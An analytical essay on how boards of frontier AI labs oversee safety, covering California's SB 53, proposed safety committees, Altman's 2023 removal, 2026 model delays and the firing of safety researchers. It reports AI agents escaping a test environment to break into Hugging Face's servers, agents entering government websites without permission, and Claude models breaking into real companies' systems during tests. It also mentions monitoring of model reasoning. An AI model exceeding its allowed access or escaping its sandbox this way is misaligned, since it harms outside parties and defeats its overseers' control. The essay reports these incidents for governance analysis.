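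In California, it is now illegal for a large AI developer to skip safety tests that are part of its published framework. If directors knew that the company was skipping the tests and let it continue, shareholders could accuse them of bad faith, and exculpation would not protect them. The law also requires the company to send whistleblowers' warnings to the board every quarter, which would make the directors' knowledge easier to prove. AmSouth's directors won in *Stone* because no warning had reached them, and directors who receive these reports would find that defence harder to use.

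A lab writes its own safety framework and can change it if it publishes the change and explains why. Directors who worry about liability may ask for vaguer promises, such as "appropriate testing" instead of a named test, so the law could make frameworks less useful. The European code limits this somewhat by describing what a framework must contain.

The claims might also be worth little. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Lawyers have little reason to bring a derivative suit until a breach of the framework costs the company hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2026 Boeing ruling would help directors who believed managers were trying to fix the problem.

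The inference is strongest for deliberate breaches. If minutes showed that a board knew its lab had skipped a required test and chose to launch because a rival was about to, the case would look more like the one against Regions Bank's directors than the one against Boeing's. Before SB 53, the directors could have defended the launch as a business decision.

### Whether to require a safety committee

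The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose requiring a board safety committee. An article in *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security, objects that board-level committees are ineffective on their own.

Requiring a board safety committee would change least at OpenAI, which already has one with a veto. It would do more at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, where AI safety competes with many other subjects for directors' attention and no group of directors is clearly responsible for studying whistleblowers' reports. Directors would also find it harder to say after an accident that they had thought safety was somebody else's job.

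Evidence from other industries supports the objection. The risk committees that the Dodd-Frank Act required banks to form did not measurably reduce risk, and Boeing already had a safety committee when the door plug blew out. Founders who control a company's votes can also fill the committee with people who agree with them. Fan and Nguyen's proposal would therefore work better if someone other than the founders chose the members, as the trust does for most of Anthropic's board, and if the committee could hire its own testers.

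A legislature could go further and forbid a lab to release its most capable models until the committee approves them. The chief executive would then have to convince the committee that a model was safe, whereas under OpenAI's rules the committee has to find a reason to stop the release. Part-time directors would still depend on the lab's staff for most of their information, and they might end up approving everything. But each vote would be recorded, along with the evidence they had seen. The directors might not mind the responsibility, because the business judgment rule protects an informed vote to release a model, as long as they don't know that the release is illegal.

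## What frontier-lab boards have done in practice

A frontier lab's directors can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board did so in November 2023 and lost the resulting fight within five days. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, but there is no public case of it doing so. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, paused or held back several models over safety, but outsiders know very little about what the directors did.

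| Date | Decision | Who announced or explained it | Directors' known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI removes Sam Altman | The board | Four of six directors decided it |
| August 2026 | OpenAI slows work on its Astra model | The company | None known |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's safety committee | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appointed him |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | The company and its head of safety systems | None known |
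| October 2026 | OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers | The company | None known |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | The chief executive | None known |

### Sam Altman's removal and return

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

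OpenAI's directors had learned much of what worried them from people other than Altman. *The Optimist* (2025), by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told directors in late 2022 that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, which was not yet public. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the shared board's approval. OpenAI's directors met for six hours without hearing about this, and one learned of it afterwards from an employee in the hallway. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

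More evidence came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified that he sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct in autumn 2023. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year by then (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little explanation (Quartz, 2026).

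OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. In its March 2024 summary of the review, the company attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or its finances. It said the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The Decoder wrote that the investigation "cleared" Altman, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check either version.

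The review's distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it sounds, because a director who is told that a safety board approved three changes, when it approved only one, can't judge whether the product is safe. In Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, a chief executive tells a tough board less. This board was tough, and if Hagey's account is right, it learned an important fact about safety only from a hallway conversation.

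The directors were much worse at carrying out their decision than at reaching it. They gave Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, almost no warning and employees few reasons. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat.

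Toner and McCauley have since argued that a lab can't be relied on to govern itself under pressure to make a profit. Jurors in Musk's case heard from both about the decision to fire Altman, CBS News reported. In her video deposition, McCauley said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined the board in 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict does not show whether the directors were right to remove Altman.

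After this outcome, a director who distrusts a frontier lab's chief executive may see dismissal as almost unworkable, especially where employees' wealth depends on the share price. Delaying one model is a much smaller step and doesn't require the board to comment on anyone's character.

### Models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman left that September, when the committee became independent of management and gained more power. In November 2025, its chair, Zico Kolter, would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

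In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules call "critical", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*. A week later Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising those rules and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI spends billions on computing, so that overhead makes the monitoring a spending decision too, and directors would normally see it in a budget even if nobody brought it to them as a safety question.

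OpenAI released Astra at the start of September, about four weeks after the reports of a slowdown. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技, notes that Kolter's committee had the final say on the release, and it did not veto Astra. The committee may have studied the new monitoring closely and found it good enough, or accepted a short briefing. CNMO also reports that Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's safety incidents, and that OpenAI didn't answer journalists' questions about his position.

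The clearest delay came later that month. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. On September 28 it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

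Beaumont describes the release as delayed, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the model at all. The difference mattered little to customers, because by November 17, seven weeks later, the research group Epoch AI was already comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with rival models.

OpenAI said that its researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1, and a manager explained the decision. This fits the company's written procedure, which leaves releases to management. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the committee influenced the decision. It may have played no part, or it may have made the decision easier, since a manager who expects a veto has good reason to withdraw a model before anyone votes.

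### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident it disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

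OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the researchers had broken or how it protects employees who raise concerns.

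The researchers give a different account. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that the head of safety told him the problem was how he had done it. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Wang had access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking a story to *The Information* about newer models being harder to monitor.

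Both sides may believe what they say. The letter acknowledges that OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", and people can honestly disagree about whether someone broke a rule that was still changing. OpenAI may also have enforced a real rule more harshly against people whose outside contacts it disliked. The company has published none of its investigation's findings, so its account is harder to check than the researchers', which contains details that OpenAI could contradict.

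Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter first to the Safety and Security Committee, because it is responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They mention rumours about a shared "board-level memo" and say nobody at the company had raised this with them. It's unclear whether the committee knew about the dismissals in advance, approved them or has answered the letter.

The dismissals matter to the board even if OpenAI was right to make them. A committee of part-time directors needs employees who will tell it, or an outside evaluator, when managers' reports are too optimistic. If the remaining researchers conclude that such conversations are dangerous, the directors will learn less and may not notice. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also help the company, which could cite them when it enforced them.

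### Whether staff can reach directors

At least some OpenAI employees can talk to directors. According to the letter, Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad behaviour. The employee who mentioned the India test in 2022 also reached a director, but only by catching one on the way out of a meeting.

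Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) discusses former OpenAI safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that he was penalized for going to the board. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and shared it with some directors after a security incident. He says the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for sharing a document with outside researchers. The company has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

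In both disputes the official reason was about confidential information, but the employees say the real reason was whom they had talked to. The similarity could reflect a habit of punishing people who go around their managers, or equally the nature of the work, because almost anything worth telling a director or an outside evaluator about a frontier model is confidential.

California's SB 53 now requires an anonymous reporting channel, which would have suited Aschenbrenner's memo if he had considered the danger catastrophic. The channel is less suited to fast decisions. Astra went from a reported slowdown to release in about four weeks, so a report filed that August could have reached the board in a quarterly summary after customers had the model. The law also doesn't cover ordinary professional disagreement, such as a researcher's view that METR should see more documents.

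Staff can also put pressure on directors without meeting them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees overturned a board decision in less than a week. In 2026, according to the letter, 394 of them signed a petition for a slower pace of AI development. A board that wanted to delay a model might therefore have more support inside the company than the directors had in 2023. But employees risk much less by signing a petition than by supporting a delay that lowers the value of their shares.

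### Tests that reached real companies

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic faulted both the testers and the models, judging that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. British government testers reported a separate incident.

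The account is detailed and fairly self-critical, but it comes from the company that made the mistake. Directors overseeing the matter would want to know how soon each incident reached them, who outside the testing team checked the analysis, and whether similar tests stopped in the meantime. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic's directors or the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust asked, or when they learned of the incidents. The disclosures span 41 days, so an average S&P 500 board would have met at most once in that time, unless an incident crossed a threshold for calling an extra meeting.

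OpenAI's directors were in one respect better placed after the Hugging Face incident, because METR published a detailed report in late August that they could compare with their managers' explanation. The researchers OpenAI later dismissed worried that the company would use their firing as an excuse to give outside auditors less access.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September. Neither board is known to have made its own statement, which is normal because boards of listed companies rarely comment on events separately from management. Their next regular chance to comment will be the proxy statements for the 2027 annual meetings, where Meta will again describe the committee that oversees AI.

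Current disclosure rules would not clearly have required companies to disclose any of these incidents. The SEC's cybersecurity rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or data, so a company whose model breaks into someone else's network may have nothing to report. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but Anthropic found no concealment. The public knows about these incidents largely because the companies or the people affected chose to disclose them.

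### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said pretraining would start in January, at least six weeks late, to give the company time to improve its security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

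Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is a partial exception to Cyert and March's theory that companies look for solutions after something goes wrong, although a good deal had gone wrong over the preceding summer.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. This is plausible because Anthropic's researchers will keep working on better methods in the meantime and its rivals have not stopped. But the estimate covers only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could improve safety far more than a three-day postponement would. A director could test this by asking in January what the company can do that it couldn't do in November.

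The delay is also cheaper than it looks. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 average about $8 billion every six weeks:

$70.7 billion × 6 / 52 ≈ $8.2 billion.

The company can use much of the computing power to serve customers and run smaller experiments in the meantime. Holding back a finished model would cost more, because the company would have paid to train it without being able to sell it.

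Amodei made the announcement as chief executive, and it isn't clear whether the directors or trustees suggested the delay, approved it or only heard about it beforehand. They probably did at least hear, because Anthropic had listed its shares only weeks earlier, and a newly listed company's directors would expect to know about a change to its main product before investors did. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. That gave the board a definite role in writing the rules but a much weaker one in applying them, and a delay like this one would fall somewhere between writing and applying.

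### How outsiders grade the labs

Several organisations grade frontier labs on safety. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For its *AI Safety Index*, the institute collects companies' public documents and questionnaire answers, which outside experts use to grade each company in six areas, including governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got an overall C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta and xAI were in the D range.

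The index gives some idea of which labs have published serious policies, but it is much less informative about boards. Governance is one of six areas, so if they count equally, a company that improved its governance from a D (one point) to an A (four points) would raise its overall score by only (4 − 1) / 6 = 0.5, or half a grade. The governance grade depends on factors such as legal structure and whistleblowing policies. The July 2025 edition credited OpenAI as the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Publishing a policy is better than keeping it secret, but it doesn't show what happens to employees who use it. The December grades also came before all of the 2026 incidents.

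Raters also disagree about how Meta and Google DeepMind compare. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the same companies' risk management and put Meta (22%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). The Future of Life Institute's index that month gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both. The two groups assess different things, so both rankings could be right, but a small difference in grades is not good evidence that one board oversees safety better than another.

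### Deference or confidentiality

These events may show that boards leave safety to managers. Executives decide most releases, and when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026, executives and safety staff explained why. Most of the directors who acted against a chief executive in 2023 lost their seats. Their successors may have concluded that it's safer to trust management unless something is obviously wrong.

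Directors may instead do a lot of work that outsiders can't see. Boards normally keep their discussions private, and a safety committee has more reason to than most, since its papers may describe how a model could help a hacker. The 2023 crisis supports this reading better than anything since. Directors had been questioning Altman's reports for about a year, while in public the board appeared content with him.

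Silence hardly helps to choose between the two. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a committee is equally likely to be passive or to be active in private. A passive committee will never announce that it has delayed a model. An active one, if it values confidentiality, might stay silent through 90% of years. After a silent year, the chance that the committee is passive has risen only from 50% to

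0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

The written procedures are better evidence, and they suggest that the board defers to managers on ordinary releases, because busy part-time directors will seldom do work that the rules let them skip. But a board that wanted to leave safety to others would not have chosen Christiano, who wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI's committee probably reviews a good deal in private and lets managers decide nearly everything. No public evidence shows whether it would refuse a release that Altman badly wanted.

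Too little is known about Anthropic's board to say how it has acted in practice. The boards of Alphabet and Meta seem more likely to defer to their founders, who control the election of directors.

Christiano also wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own committee has given outsiders almost nothing to judge it by. Each year, it could publish how many releases it reviewed, how often it asked for more tests or safeguards, and how often it made the company wait, without naming a model or revealing a weakness. Lawsuits are now the main way outsiders learn what a lab's directors knew. Musk's case reached trial about two and a half years after the events of November 2023. Over the same length of time, OpenAI went from GPT-4 to models that could break into another company's servers.
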